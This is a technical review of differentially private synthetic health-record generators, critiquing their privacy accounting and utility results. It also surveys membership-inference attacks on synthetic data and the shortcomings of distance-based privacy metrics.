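A neural network outputs continuous numbers, so a health record has to be converted to numbers for training, and the generator's output converted back to codes and categories. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data Using Generative Adversarial Networks*. A category with k options becomes k columns, with exactly one set to 1 and the rest to 0. A generator that fills in each column separately can produce a patient with two types of insurance, or none, so its last layer has to link the k values so that raising one lowers the others. Clinical rules, such as no prostate cancer in women, need an extra penalty during training.

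Developers have to put measurements on a common scale, usually by setting the lowest value in each column to 0 and the highest to 1. In the MIMIC-IV patients that Yan and colleagues selected, body mass index ranged from 0 to 107,840. One typing error like this would squeeze all the other patients into a tiny part of the scale. Using the highest value is also a privacy problem, because it belongs to one patient. Developers can avoid both problems by choosing a plausible range without looking at the data.

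Missing values also carry information. *IGAMT* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a glucose test that a doctor doesn't order because the patient's vital signs are normal. Filling the gap with an average value would erase that information. Visits also come at irregular intervals, and some measurements are taken hourly while others are taken monthly.

GAN training is unstable even without these difficulties. Yan and colleagues recommend training the model several times from scratch and checking the synthetic data at many points in each run, because the best version is often not the one with the lowest training error. Complicated records need this trial and error, but with DP all of it uses up privacy budget.

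### DPGAN and its missing training steps

In *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of data as medGAN, a table of diagnosis codes from MIMIC-III. Their system, DPGAN, is a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator gives each record a score instead of a probability of being real. The gap between the average scores of real and synthetic records measures how far apart the two datasets are. This makes training more stable, provided the score cannot change too sharply between similar records. The original Wasserstein GAN ensures this by keeping every discriminator weight within a fixed range.

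Xie and colleagues used the same limit on the weights to protect privacy. Bounding the weights and the data also bounds each patient's gradient, so they could add noise to the discriminator's gradients without clipping them first. They set δ at 0.00001, a little under half of 1/n, where n is the number of patients, and tried several values of ε.

Their proof does not support these values. It computes ε for a single round of training (a few discriminator steps and one generator step), then assigns the same ε to the finished generator. But training repeats this round many times, 500,000 in their experiment on handwritten digits. If ε grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it would be about 700 times larger after 500,000 rounds.

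Even for one round, the formula is outside its valid range, because it holds only when ε is below some constant times q²T, where q is the chance of picking a given record and T is the number of steps. In the health-record experiment, a round had two discriminator steps and q was 1.1%, so q²T is about 0.0002. At ε = 1, the formula gives noise only a tenth as large as the biggest gradient a patient could have. Real gradients may be much smaller than that limit, so DPGAN may have leaked little, but the proof does not establish this.

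Xie and colleagues report the utility results for health records only as charts. As the noise increased, the code frequencies in the synthetic data became less accurate, and classifiers trained on that data became somewhat worse. The inaccurate frequencies are a loss of utility, because DP does not try to hide how common a disease is. Xie and colleagues instead describe them as protection, since an insurer could not learn from them how rare a disease is. They ran no attack on the synthetic patients.

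### PATE-GAN: noise in votes

PATE-GAN, which Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar introduced in 2019, does without DP-SGD. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021) traces it to an earlier method for classifiers, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). It works as follows:

1. Divide the real patients among k networks, the teachers, so that each patient's record goes to only one teacher.
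2. Train each teacher as an ordinary discriminator, without noise, on its own patients and the generator's output.
3. Have all the teachers classify each new artificial record as real or fake. Count the votes, add random noise to both totals, and label the record according to the larger one.
4. Train another discriminator, the student, on the artificial records with these labels, and train the generator against the student.

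The student never receives a real record, so information about the patients reaches the generator only through the noisy votes. One patient can affect only one teacher, and so only one vote on each record. If 90 of 100 teachers vote "fake", neither a single patient nor a little noise is likely to change the outcome, and the label reveals almost nothing about any one patient, though it reveals more when the vote is close, such as 52 to 48.

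Each label uses some of the privacy budget, and each teacher has only a fraction of the patients. Researchers have tested PATE-GAN on a dataset of 858 women, 52 of whom had a biopsy result that pointed to cervical cancer. With ten teachers, each would train on about five positive cases. Jordon and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, but auditors later found faults in several implementations of PATE-GAN, so its published results may have weaker privacy than stated.

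### Two million hospital admissions

In *Generation of Differentially Private Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records*, Chin-Cheong, Sutter and Vogt (2020) generated diagnoses, procedures, categorical values and numerical values together. They trained on 2,388,060 admissions from 2012 to 2016 in New Zealand's national dataset of hospital admissions and tested on 485,406 from 2017. After they grouped related codes, each admission had 828 columns.

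One study compared a version of medGAN with two Wasserstein GANs. The best performer was the Wasserstein GAN that replaces the limit on the weights with a penalty on sharp changes in the score. Retraining this model with noise in the discriminator's gradients, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, used up the privacy budget after 20 epochs, before training had stabilised.

To test utility, they trained classifiers to predict whether a patient would return to hospital and scored them on the real admissions from 2017. They had balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

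| Classifier trained on | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real admissions | 0.80 | 0.82 | 72% |
| Synthetic admissions, no DP | 0.76 | 0.78 | 69% |
| Synthetic admissions, ε = 1 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 60% |

Mohammadi and colleagues list this study with an AUC of 80% without privacy, 66% at ε = 1 and 68% at ε = 10. The 80% is for the classifier trained on real data, so the drop from 80% includes the loss from using a GAN. DP itself lowered the AUC by 10 points, from 76% for the GAN without DP to 66% at ε = 1. The original article shows the result for ε = 10 only in a chart. If 68% is right, making ε ten times as large recovered only 2 of the 10 points, which suggests that the noise was not the only problem. Clipping, or training settings chosen for a GAN without noise, may have lowered the AUC as much.

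The guarantee is weaker than ε = 1 suggests. Its δ of 0.00001 is about 24 times 1/n, where n is the number of training records (over two million). The guarantee also covers single admissions, although the task is about patients who have several, so ε is 5 for a patient with five admissions. Chin-Cheong and colleagues saved the model after every epoch and kept the version whose output was closest to the real data, without counting the privacy loss from this choice. They did not test the generator with attacks.

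### Noise in the autoencoder: RDP-CGAN and IGAMT

Torfi, Fox and Reddy (2022), in *Differentially private synthetic medical data generation using convolutional GANs*, reused medGAN's idea of an autoencoder that turns mixed data into continuous numbers. Their system, RDP-CGAN, uses convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a record to find patterns among neighbouring columns or moments in time. Without DP, removing the autoencoder lowered the AUROC for predicting deaths in MIMIC-III from 0.74 to 0.69. Removing it did not reduce performance on heart and brain signals, which are purely continuous.

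The autoencoder learns from real patients' records, so it needs noise as well. The finished generator uses only the decoder, the half that expands the compressed numbers into a record. But the decoder learns from the encoder's output, so Torfi and colleagues clipped the gradients of both halves and the discriminator, and added noise to them.

They added up the privacy loss with Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which measures the difference between two output distributions at a chosen order α. A larger α gives more weight to rare outputs that are much more likely with a patient's record than without it. At a fixed α, the losses of the autoencoder and the GAN simply add. If the total is ε_α, the whole system satisfies ordinary DP with

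ε = ε_α + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1),

and the developers can try many values of α and report the smallest result. The table shows the AUROC of classifiers tested on real data. The three private systems all have ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Dataset (records) | Real data | RDP-CGAN without DP | RDP-CGAN | PATE-GAN | DPGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III deaths (12,127) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
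| Cervical cancer (858) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Epileptic seizures (11,500) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Heart signals, PTB (14,552) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Cardiovascular disease (70,000) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Heart rhythm, MIT-BIH (109,444) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

RDP-CGAN did best on five of the six datasets, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Torfi and colleagues found no public code for PATE-GAN and wrote their own version, and they acknowledge that part of their advantage may come from tighter privacy accounting. DPGAN may also have been a weak baseline. *Private GANs, Revisited* (2023) argues that developers often train private GANs with procedures designed for ordinary ones. Noise slows the discriminator's learning, so it needs more training steps for each step of the generator.

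The cervical cancer result is puzzling because DP normally does the most damage on small datasets, yet the smallest dataset here lost only 0.03 and the largest lost 0.13. Perhaps a few columns almost determine the biopsy result, so even a crude generator preserves the information the classifier uses. The test set can also have contained only a few positive cases, since the whole dataset had 52.

The records in the largest dataset come from 47 people, about 2,300 per person. An ε of 1 per record gives these people no meaningful guarantee. Each MIMIC-III record is an admission, and some patients have several. Torfi and colleagues ran no attack either.

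IGAMT, Wang and colleagues' generator, shows why noise in the encoder matters. It handles missing values by generating a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that marks which measurements exist. It also generates the time between visits. Wang and colleagues trained it on 14,024 emergency-department records at ε = 1.5 and δ = 0.00001. To add less noise, they left the encoder and most of the decoder unprotected. They released a copy of the decoder, the "imitator", and added noise to two discriminators and to the last layer that the decoder and its copy share.

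But the discriminators learn from data that have passed through the unprotected networks. A patient's record can therefore influence a discriminator even in steps that did not select it, which the moments accountant assumes is impossible, so the stated ε of 1.5 does not follow from the proof. A blood pressure classifier trained on IGAMT's synthetic data reached 82% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for one trained on real data, but the article does not say whether the version with DP generated the synthetic data. It also reports no privacy attacks.

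### DP-CGANS and rare categories

Sun and colleagues (2022) dealt with unbalanced data in *Improving Correlation Capture in Generating Imbalanced Data using Differentially Private Conditional GANs*. Patients with a particular disease are usually a small minority, so a GAN can fool its discriminator fairly well without ever generating a record of one. Their system, DP-CGANS, gives the generator an extra input that specifies a category, which lets developers generate records from the minority. It adds noise to the gradients during training. They found that it preserved the relations between columns better than comparable models on three public datasets and two sets of personal health data.

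Conditional training can make privacy accounting harder. If 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and half of each group of 100 training records must come from them, each of these patients has a 50% chance of being in the group, instead of 1%. Using 1% for everyone in the accounting would understate the privacy loss of the patients with the disease, who are the easiest to recognise.

Mohammadi and colleagues list a tabular generator by Sun and colleagues, probably DP-CGANS, among the few medical systems tested for both identity and attribute disclosure. They report that its error score rises from about 0.75 without DP to about 1.2 at both ε = 1 and ε = 10.

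### Why private synthetic data can produce false discoveries

All of these studies measured utility by comparing distributions or by training a predictor. Medical researchers often need data to answer other kinds of questions, such as whether a side effect is more common in one group than in another. Synthetic data can pass both tests and still give wrong answers to such questions.

Suppose a side effect has the same 20% rate in two groups of 250 patients. By chance, the number of affected patients in each group varies with a standard deviation of 6.3. A significance test at the 5% level allows for this variation, and 5% of the time it finds a difference that does not exist.

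Now suppose a generator without DP learns the observed counts exactly and produces 250 synthetic patients for each group. The counts now vary for two reasons: chance decided who was in the original data, and chance decides again which synthetic patients the generator draws. The test allows for only one of these. If DP also adds noise whose variance is r times the ordinary sampling variance, the probability of a false positive is

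P(|Z| > 1.96 / √(2 + r)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. Without DP (r = 0), this is 17%. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the sampling, 6.3 patients, it is 26%, and with twice as much noise it is 42%. Noise of 6.3 patients is roughly what one would add to a table of counts at ε = 0.22, so a total ε of 1 would pay for only four or five such tables.

Drawing more synthetic patients makes this worse. An analyst who draws ten times as many from the generator without DP will find a false difference 55% of the time, because the test counts each one as new evidence even though the extra patients add no information about the real ones. Drawing them does not reduce privacy.

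In *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* (2024), Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues ran four common significance tests on the output of five private generators, using simulated data, a prostate cancer dataset of 500 patients and a cardiovascular dataset of 70,000. Many of the combinations produced far more false positives than the tests should allow, especially at an ε of 1 or less. One method, which smooths a noisy histogram, kept false positives within the limit at every ε they tried, but it detected real differences reasonably well only with a large dataset and an ε of at least 5.

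An analyst who knows how the noise affects a result can correct for it. If the hospital has added noise to a table of counts, it can publish the amount, which makes the correction feasible. With a GAN, nobody has a simple formula for how noise in millions of gradient steps affects the difference between two groups.

Miletic and Sariyar (2025), in *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, reviewed 115 studies and found that most checked descriptive statistics or predictions, with little attention to valid inference. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) did consider inference in *Differentially Private Normalizing Flows for Density Estimation, Data Synthesis, and Variational Inference*. They trained a private normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible path from random noise to data, on data from patients with pulmonary hypertension, and assessed its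 output for both inference and prediction.

### Why small groups lose the most

A short calculation shows why DP-SGD has trouble with rare diagnoses. Suppose n patients have the diagnosis, and their gradients all point in the same direction. Over T training steps each patient takes part about qT times, with a gradient of length at most C, so together they push the network by at most nqTC. The noise in that direction is fresh at every step and partly cancels out, leaving about σC√T. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore at most

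nq√T / σ.

In the bound of Abadi and colleagues, ε is also proportional to q√T / σ, so the ratio is proportional to n × ε, whatever the number of steps or the size of the training groups. A disease with 50 patients needs an ε of 10 to stand out as clearly as one with 500 patients does at ε = 1. It may need an even larger ε, since patients with a rare disease may also differ from one another in many ways.

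To test DPGAN, Xie and colleagues tried to train a classifier for each code, which is impossible if every synthetic patient has the same value for that code. As they added noise, more codes dropped out of their charts for this reason. The remaining points make the generator look better than it was, because they leave out the codes it lost completely.

Chin-Cheong and colleagues also found that their generators reproduced average patients well but unusual ones badly. At ε = 1, the share of admissions with a given code was wrong by 0.54 percentage points on average, compared with 0.08 without DP. An error of that size could erase a diagnosis found in one in 500 admissions, or triple its frequency.

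They nevertheless concluded that DP introduced no bias between men and women or between age groups, and suggested that it might even reduce it. With real data, the classifier was right for 76% of patients up to age 18 and 70% of those over 50. With private synthetic data, it was right for about 61% of each group. Accuracy fell in both groups, and the gap closed because it fell more for the younger patients. AUROC fell most for people aged 19 to 50, from 0.80 to 0.64. All of these groups are large, so the comparison cannot show what happened to patients with rare diseases.

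*Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (2024) cites two studies that looked at small groups more directly. *Can You Fake It Until You Make It?* (2021), by Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues, tested whether synthetic images from private GANs could make up for a shortage of real images of some groups. The images were so poor that classifiers trained on them performed badly, and no private GAN tested achieved privacy, utility and fairness together. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2022) studied tabular data. Some private generators overstated the size of small groups and others understated it, but in both cases classifier accuracy fell most for those groups. Checking a group's size in the synthetic data is therefore not enough to show that classifiers will work well for it.

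Data preparation can remove rare diagnoses before DP is applied. Yan and colleagues removed every diagnosis found in fewer than 5 in 100,000 patients before training, because a GAN cannot learn anything reliable about diagnoses that rare.

### Adding noise to counts instead

An older approach needs no neural network. The developers count how many patients have each combination of values in a few columns, such as age group and diabetes, and add noise to these tables of counts, called marginals. They then fit a statistical model to the noisy marginals and draw synthetic patients from it. Fredrikson and colleagues used an early version of this approach to generate their private synthetic data for warfarin.

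A dataset with 828 columns has 342,378 pairs of columns, far too many to measure, so the main problem is choosing which ones to measure. MST, which won a contest held by the American standards agency NIST in 2018, first makes a noisy count for each column. It then privately picks strongly related pairs that link all the columns into a tree, and measures those pairs. *AIM* (2022) describes a method that works in rounds. Each round selects a table that the current model gets badly wrong, favouring tables where the expected improvement is larger than the noise, then measures that table and updates the model. The rounds continue until the privacy budget runs out. Users can specify in advance which combinations of columns matter to them.

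How much noise would this involve? A patient changes only one cell of each table, by 1. If the noise in a table has standard deviation s, the table costs ρ = 1/(2s²) in a form of accounting called zero-concentrated DP. The costs of all tables add up, and the total converts to

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the total ρ is about 0.021. If we divide it equally among all 828 columns of the New Zealand data and 827 pairs, ignoring the share needed to choose the pairs, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 200 admissions. Among 2.4 million admissions, that is less than 0.01 percentage points, compared with an average error of 0.54 points in the private GAN and 0.08 in the GAN without DP. Noisy counts would therefore give the frequency of each code far more accurately than either GAN.

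This advantage depends on the size of the dataset. With the 46,520 patients and 1,071 codes of MIMIC-III, the noise would be about 230 patients per count. The average code has only about 480 patients, so the noise would obscure many of the rarer codes. The model also contains only the relations that somebody measured, and a predictor may depend on combinations of many columns. Numeric values have to be divided into ranges first, and a series of visits does not fit easily into small tables.

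For ordinary tables with a moderate number of columns, the evidence favours methods based on counts. In *Benchmarking Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation Algorithms* (2021), Tao, McKenna and colleagues compared how well methods of both kinds preserved distributions, correlations and the accuracy of classifiers. Methods based on marginals performed best, while the GANs often failed to beat very simple baselines. Two of the researchers also helped design MST and AIM, but the result agrees with the calculation above.

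Medical researchers have made little use of count-based methods. Xie and colleagues, Chin-Cheong and colleagues, Torfi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues either compared their systems only with other neural networks or made no comparison. Of the six studies of tabular data generation listed by Mohammadi and colleagues, five combine Gaussian noise with the kind of privacy accountant used for training neural networks. However, their review covers only deep learning, so it may have missed studies that used counts. Without a comparison with count-based methods, a result like RDP-CGAN's 0.67 on MIMIC-III shows that it beat two other GANs, but not whether a GAN was the right choice.

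### A generator with one budget per patient

*Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records* (Ahmed, September 2026) applies the noisy-statistics approach to a series of visits. Ahmed treats everything about one patient as a single unit: up to 14 visits with six measurements each, the gaps between visits, the missing values and the outcome. Ahmed fixes the range of each measurement in advance, joins a patient's 84 values into one vector and scales the vector down if its norm exceeds a limit L.

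The generator then needs only averages over patients, such as the average product of each pair of values, which is used to calculate how the values vary together. Replacing one of N patients changes the table of these averages by at most 2L²/N. Ahmed adds Gaussian noise in proportion to this limit and records the privacy loss from every released statistic in a ledger. Further noisy statistics describe the missing values and the time between visits. All later steps are post-processing of these statistics. The generated measurements follow an ordinary multivariate normal distribution, with no neural network involved, although the title mentions diffusion.

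The privacy budget of ε = 12 with δ = 0.00001 covers a patient's whole record. Chin-Cheong and colleagues used a stricter ε of 1, but it covers only a single admission. Under their guarantee, a patient with 12 admissions would also have an ε of 12, with a much larger δ.

Ahmed tested the generator on five simulated populations of 720 patients, about 500 of them for training. The task was to predict a deterioration that about 9% of patients suffered. The generator reached an average AUPRC of 0.34, compared with 0.32 for a simpler private version that ignored the relations between measurements. A private method that used noisy counts of how often patients moved from one state to another between visits did better than both, with an AUPRC of 0.37 in the results table but 0.42 in the text.

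None of the differences between Ahmed's generator and the simpler version was statistically significant, and none could have been, because with five populations the smallest p-value the chosen test can give is 0.0625. Ahmed also made the generator produce extra patients who had deteriorated in a small disadvantaged group. The AUPRC for the group with the worst predictions was still 0.18, compared with 0.22 for the simpler version and 0.26 for the count-based method.

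Unlike most earlier developers, Ahmed attacked the generator. A membership attack did no better than guessing. In another test, Ahmed planted four copies of an extreme patient in the training data, and 1.8% of the synthetic patients came close to it, compared with 28.8% for the simpler private version. The simpler version may not have copied the planted patient, since a generator that produces many extreme patients would produce some close to it anyway. Training both versions again without the planted copies would show whether it did. The "real" patients in all these tests came from a simulator too, and Ahmed warns that the simulator's equations may favour a generator built from averages.

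## Attacks on synthetic records and the tests that miss them, from 2019

Unlike Ahmed, many developers saw no need to attack their own generators, because no synthetic row belongs to a real person. *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) quotes one promise that such datasets "contain no personal data".

But a synthetic dataset can leak without containing a copy. Suppose only one patient in a hospital's records has a bill above $2 million, and a simple generator fills each column separately by drawing from the real values in that column. It will almost never reproduce this patient's whole row, but bills above $2 million can appear in its output only if the patient was in the training data.

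### Searching for the nearest synthetic record

The earliest attacks relied on overfitting, where a generator's output resembles the training records more than it resembles other real records. *LOGAN* (2017) presents the first study of membership inference on generative models, with retina photographs among the test data. The attacker trains a second GAN on the synthetic data and uses its discriminator to score real records. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) describes a simpler method, which counts the synthetic records close to the target's record.

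Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, simplified the attack further and then corrected its main weakness. Their attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Collect about as many synthetic records as there were training records.
2. Find the synthetic record closest to the target's real record, and note the distance.
3. Train another generator on different patients, and find the distance from the target to the closest record it produces.
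4. Subtract the second distance from the first. If the result is below some threshold, conclude that the target was in the training data.

Steps 3 and 4 are the correction, which Chen and colleagues call calibration. A patient whose only diagnosis is high blood pressure will have a close match in the output of any generator, so a small distance is weak evidence that the patient was in the training data. A patient with twelve diagnoses will be far from every synthetic record. Subtracting the second distance removes most of this difference between common and unusual patients, and it improved the attack in every setting Chen and colleagues tried.

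They tested the attack on the MIMIC-III diagnosis codes that Choi and colleagues had used for medGAN, removing duplicate lists of codes, which left 41,307 patients. The attack worked better on a Wasserstein GAN than on medGAN, and it weakened on both as the training set grew. An attacker who has the generator, not just its output, can search for the random input whose output is closest to the target. This stronger attack still worked on generators trained on 8,192 patients. A hospital therefore takes less risk if it publishes synthetic data but keeps the generator private.

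In experiments with celebrity photographs, the attack worked better when the researchers kept all of a person's pictures together, either in the training data or out of it, than when they split the pictures at random. Tests on single records may likewise underestimate the risk to a patient with many records.

### Comparing the synthetic data with the population

van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, developed the idea behind calibration into an attack called DOMIAS. For a record x, the attacker computes the score

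p_G(x) / p_R(x),

where p_G is the density of synthetic records around x, and p_R is the density of real records there, estimated from a separate sample of patients.

Suppose 300 in every 10,000 real patients have records much like Anna's, and so do 300 in every 10,000 synthetic patients. Her score is 1, so the synthetic data are no evidence that she was in the training data. Only 1 in 10,000 real patients has a record like Boris's, but 5 in 10,000 synthetic patients do. His score is 5, most likely because the generator learned from his record. An attacker who looked only for close synthetic records would have picked Anna, because she has far more of them.

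The score also stays the same when a column's scale changes. Replacing a laboratory value with its logarithm, for example, changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Distances do depend on the scale, so two analysts who scale the columns differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same patient.

The attacker needs real data on similar people to estimate p_R. Van Breugel and colleagues consider this realistic because a hospital can't control what data attackers obtain elsewhere. *TAMIS* (2025) describes a later attack, MAMA-MIA, for attackers who also know which method generated the synthetic data and all of its settings.

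In a private dataset of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, van Breugel and colleagues found a distinct minority who took angiotensin II receptor blockers, a type of blood pressure drug. They trained a variational autoencoder, a generator that learns to compress records and rebuild them, and attacked its output with DOMIAS. The attack worked significantly better on this minority than on the other patients. Most of the older attacks made the minority look safer because few synthetic records lay near it, so a hospital that relied on them would have underestimated the risk to these patients.

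In other experiments, on house prices, DOMIAS became more successful with longer training, fewer training records and more published synthetic data.

### Training generators with and without one patient

An attacker interested in one particular person can do better than searching for overfitting in general. The attacker can find out by experiment what that person's record does to a generator's output. Stadler and colleagues built such an attack from shadow models, which are generators the attacker trains to imitate the hospital's:

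1. Draw several training sets from data on similar patients.
2. Train a generator on each, produce synthetic datasets from it, and label them "out".
3. Add the target's record to each training set, train again, and label the new synthetic datasets "in".
4. Summarise every synthetic dataset with a list of numbers, and train a classifier to tell "in" from "out".
5. Apply the classifier to the dataset that the hospital has published.

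The attacks used three kinds of summary: simple statistics such as means and variances, the distribution of each column, and the correlations between columns. The measure of success was the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

Their medical data came from the Texas hospital discharge file for 2013, with 18 columns per patient. Each experiment used 1,000 patients for training and produced 1,000 synthetic ones. They attacked ten patients in the file, five random and five unusual. Three of the unusual patients had very high charges, and two had an exceptionally high risk of death and severity of illness.

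Three of the generators had no DP. IndHist draws each column separately from that column's distribution in the real data, BayNet also models which columns depend on one another, and CTGAN is a GAN. The attack hardly worked on random patients under any of the three. When it used simple statistics, however, its advantage averaged more than 0.2 for four of the five unusual patients under every generator, and under CTGAN it exceeded 0.7 for three of them. For one of those three, it was above 0.995, so CTGAN's output revealed this patient's presence about as clearly as the real data would have.

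Which patients were exposed depended on the generator and on the summary the attack used. In a second dataset, from the American census, IndHist left some people open to an attack based on correlations, although it doesn't model correlations. Unusual values that change the individual columns can also change the correlations measured in the output. A hospital therefore can't determine who is safe by checking which patterns its generator was designed to learn.

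The numbers are small, and Stadler and colleagues picked the unusual patients because they expected them to be vulnerable. So the results cannot show how many patients are exposed, but they refute the claim that synthetic data protect everyone.

### Leaks at ε = 0.1, and the price of repairing them

Stadler and colleagues also tested PATE-GAN and PrivBayes, a private version of BayNet that adds noise to counts. They set ε to 0.1, which should limit the attacker's advantage to about e^0.1 − 1, or 0.105. But the advantage was above 0.9 for two of the five unusual Texas patients.

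The proofs were correct but didn't cover everything the programs did. Both programs read the range of each numeric column and the list of possible categories from the real data without adding noise, so the patient with the highest bill affected the range of the synthetic bills. Stadler and colleagues changed the programs so that users supply the ranges and categories from another source. They took the Texas categories from the public description of the file and the ranges from another year's patients. The advantage then stayed within its limit for most of the unusual patients. They suspected that the remaining patients had some connection to the other year's data, or that the programs still had undiscovered faults.

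The repair made the synthetic data less accurate. Average accommodation charges were between $9,000 and $11,000 in the real data, but between $218,000 and $232,000 in BayNet's output. Noise cannot be the reason, because BayNet has no DP. The program divides each numeric column into 25 ranges, and the highest bill from another year may have made these ranges very wide. If the lowest range ran from $0 to $450,000 and the program spread patients evenly across it, their average bill would be $225,000. With the exact ranges from the real data, the error fell from $215,000 to $9,000 for BayNet, and from $621,000 to $34,000 for PrivBayes at ε = 10. But the attack worked again, with an advantage of at least 0.65 for three of the five patients at every ε.

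Stadler and colleagues treat this as a direct trade-off between privacy and utility. That seems too pessimistic, because a hospital could put bills on a logarithmic scale, cap them at a figure chosen in advance, or use a little of its privacy budget to find a suitable range.

The loss for prediction was much smaller. They trained classifiers to sort patients into five levels of mortality risk and tested them on real patients from 2014.

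| Classifier trained on | Accuracy, 1,000 patients | Accuracy, 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| BayNet, no DP | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

Compared with BayNet, DP reduced accuracy by 6 percentage points with 1,000 patients but only half a point with 5,000. This is expected if the noise stays the same while the counts grow.

They compared these generators with an older method, based on a procedure published by England's health service. The method coarsens categories, dates and places, caps high values, deletes rows with rare categories, and makes the demographic columns k-anonymous with k = 10. A classifier trained on 1,000 patient records processed this way reached 70.5%, better than with either generator. The method protected unusual patients well if it deleted their rows, but for the other three, at least one attack had an advantage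 of 0.7 or more. PrivBayes protected these three much better. For one of them, the advantage was 0.23 at ε = 10 and 0.03 at ε = 1.

Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offer no better trade-off than the older method, but their results support a narrower conclusion. PrivBayes gave more even protection than the older method but worse predictions. Neither method could preserve an unusual patient's influence while hiding it, because an analyst studying rare cases needs the same effect that an attacker would look for. In the real data, including one such patient raised the chance of a correct prediction for a similar patient by 19 percentage points, compared with 2 points in data from PrivBayes at ε = 1.

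### Choosing which patients to attack

Attacks with shadow models are slow because the attacker has to train new generators for each target. In *Achilles' Heels*, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023) needed 1.5 to 6 hours per record, so testing everyone in a dataset of 1,000 people could take up to 250 days. Researchers therefore attack only a few records, and their estimate of the risk depends on which ones they choose.

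Stadler and colleagues had looked for rare values in single columns. This can miss people whose values are each common but rarely occur together, such as a 25-year-old with dementia. Meeus and colleagues instead calculated each real record's average distance to its five nearest neighbours in the real data and chose the ten most isolated records. The distance uses all columns and can be calculated without a generator.

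They compared this with three other ways of choosing ten targets: random choice, the search for rare values, and a method they call log-likelihood. Log-likelihood multiplies the frequencies of a person's values as if the columns were independent and picks the people with the lowest products. They used the same attack each time. It counts how many synthetic records match the target on each of many combinations of columns, then feeds the counts to a classifier trained on 4,000 shadow datasets.

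The table gives the average AUROC, here the probability that the attack scores a synthetic dataset made with the target higher than one made without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Synthpop is a generator that uses decision trees to fill in one column at a time.

| How the targets were chosen | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | US census, Synthpop | US census, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
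| Rare values | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Distance to neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

BayNet looks almost safe on the British data when the targets are random, with a score of 0.54. The score rises to 0.86 when the same attack is run on the same generator and data with isolated targets. These were census records, but isolated patients are probably more common in health records because those have more columns.

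Meeus and colleagues warn that deleting the most isolated patients' records before training may not protect the rest, because in earlier experiments with other kinds of model, removing the most vulnerable records made some of the remaining ones more vulnerable. Deleting them would also remove the patients with rare diseases, whom researchers may most want to study.

### How distance scores can approve a leaking dataset

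Since good attacks take so long, companies and researchers often use similarity-based metrics instead, which need only one synthetic dataset and a few minutes of computing. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, describe the three most popular ones:

- *Distance to closest record (DCR)* is the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record.
- *Nearest neighbour distance ratio (NNDR)* divides that distance by the distance to the second-nearest training record. A low ratio means that the synthetic record is much closer to one real person than to anyone else.
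- *Identical match share (IMS)* is the number of synthetic records that exactly match a training record.

To turn these measures into a test, developers set aside some real records and also measure their distances to the training records. For DCR and NNDR, they usually compare the 5th percentile, the value that 5% of records fall below. The synthetic dataset passes if its 5th percentile is at least as high as that of the held-out records and it has no more exact matches than they do. Some developers also use average DCR to rank generators.

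The comparison with held-out records is sensible, since it allows for the fact that many patients resemble one another. Dar and colleagues relied on the same idea when they counted copied scans. The trouble comes from reducing a thousand distances to one number. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 held-out patients and produces 1,000 synthetic ones, with these results:

| | Held-out patients | Synthetic patients |
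|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the closest training record | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 5th percentile of the distance | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Exact matches with a training record | 3 | 1 |

By all these measures, the synthetic patients are less similar to the training data than the held-out real patients are. But the one synthetic record that exactly matches a training record is a copy of the only patient in the region with a certain inherited disease. A neighbour who knows about the disease can find the record and read the patient's HIV status, psychiatric diagnoses and all the other data in it. The three held-out patients with exact matches are young adults with no diagnoses, and their matches reveal nothing because many people have the same record.

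The copy barely affects the scores. If the other 999 synthetic records have an average distance of 0.32, including the copy lowers the average to 0.3197. The 5th percentile depends on roughly the 50th-closest record, so it would not change even if the 49 closest were all copies. NNDR has the same weakness. Only the count of exact matches changes noticeably, but it increases by one whether the copied record reveals an inherited disease or shows that the patient is healthy. If the generator had changed the patient's age by one year, the count would have been zero.

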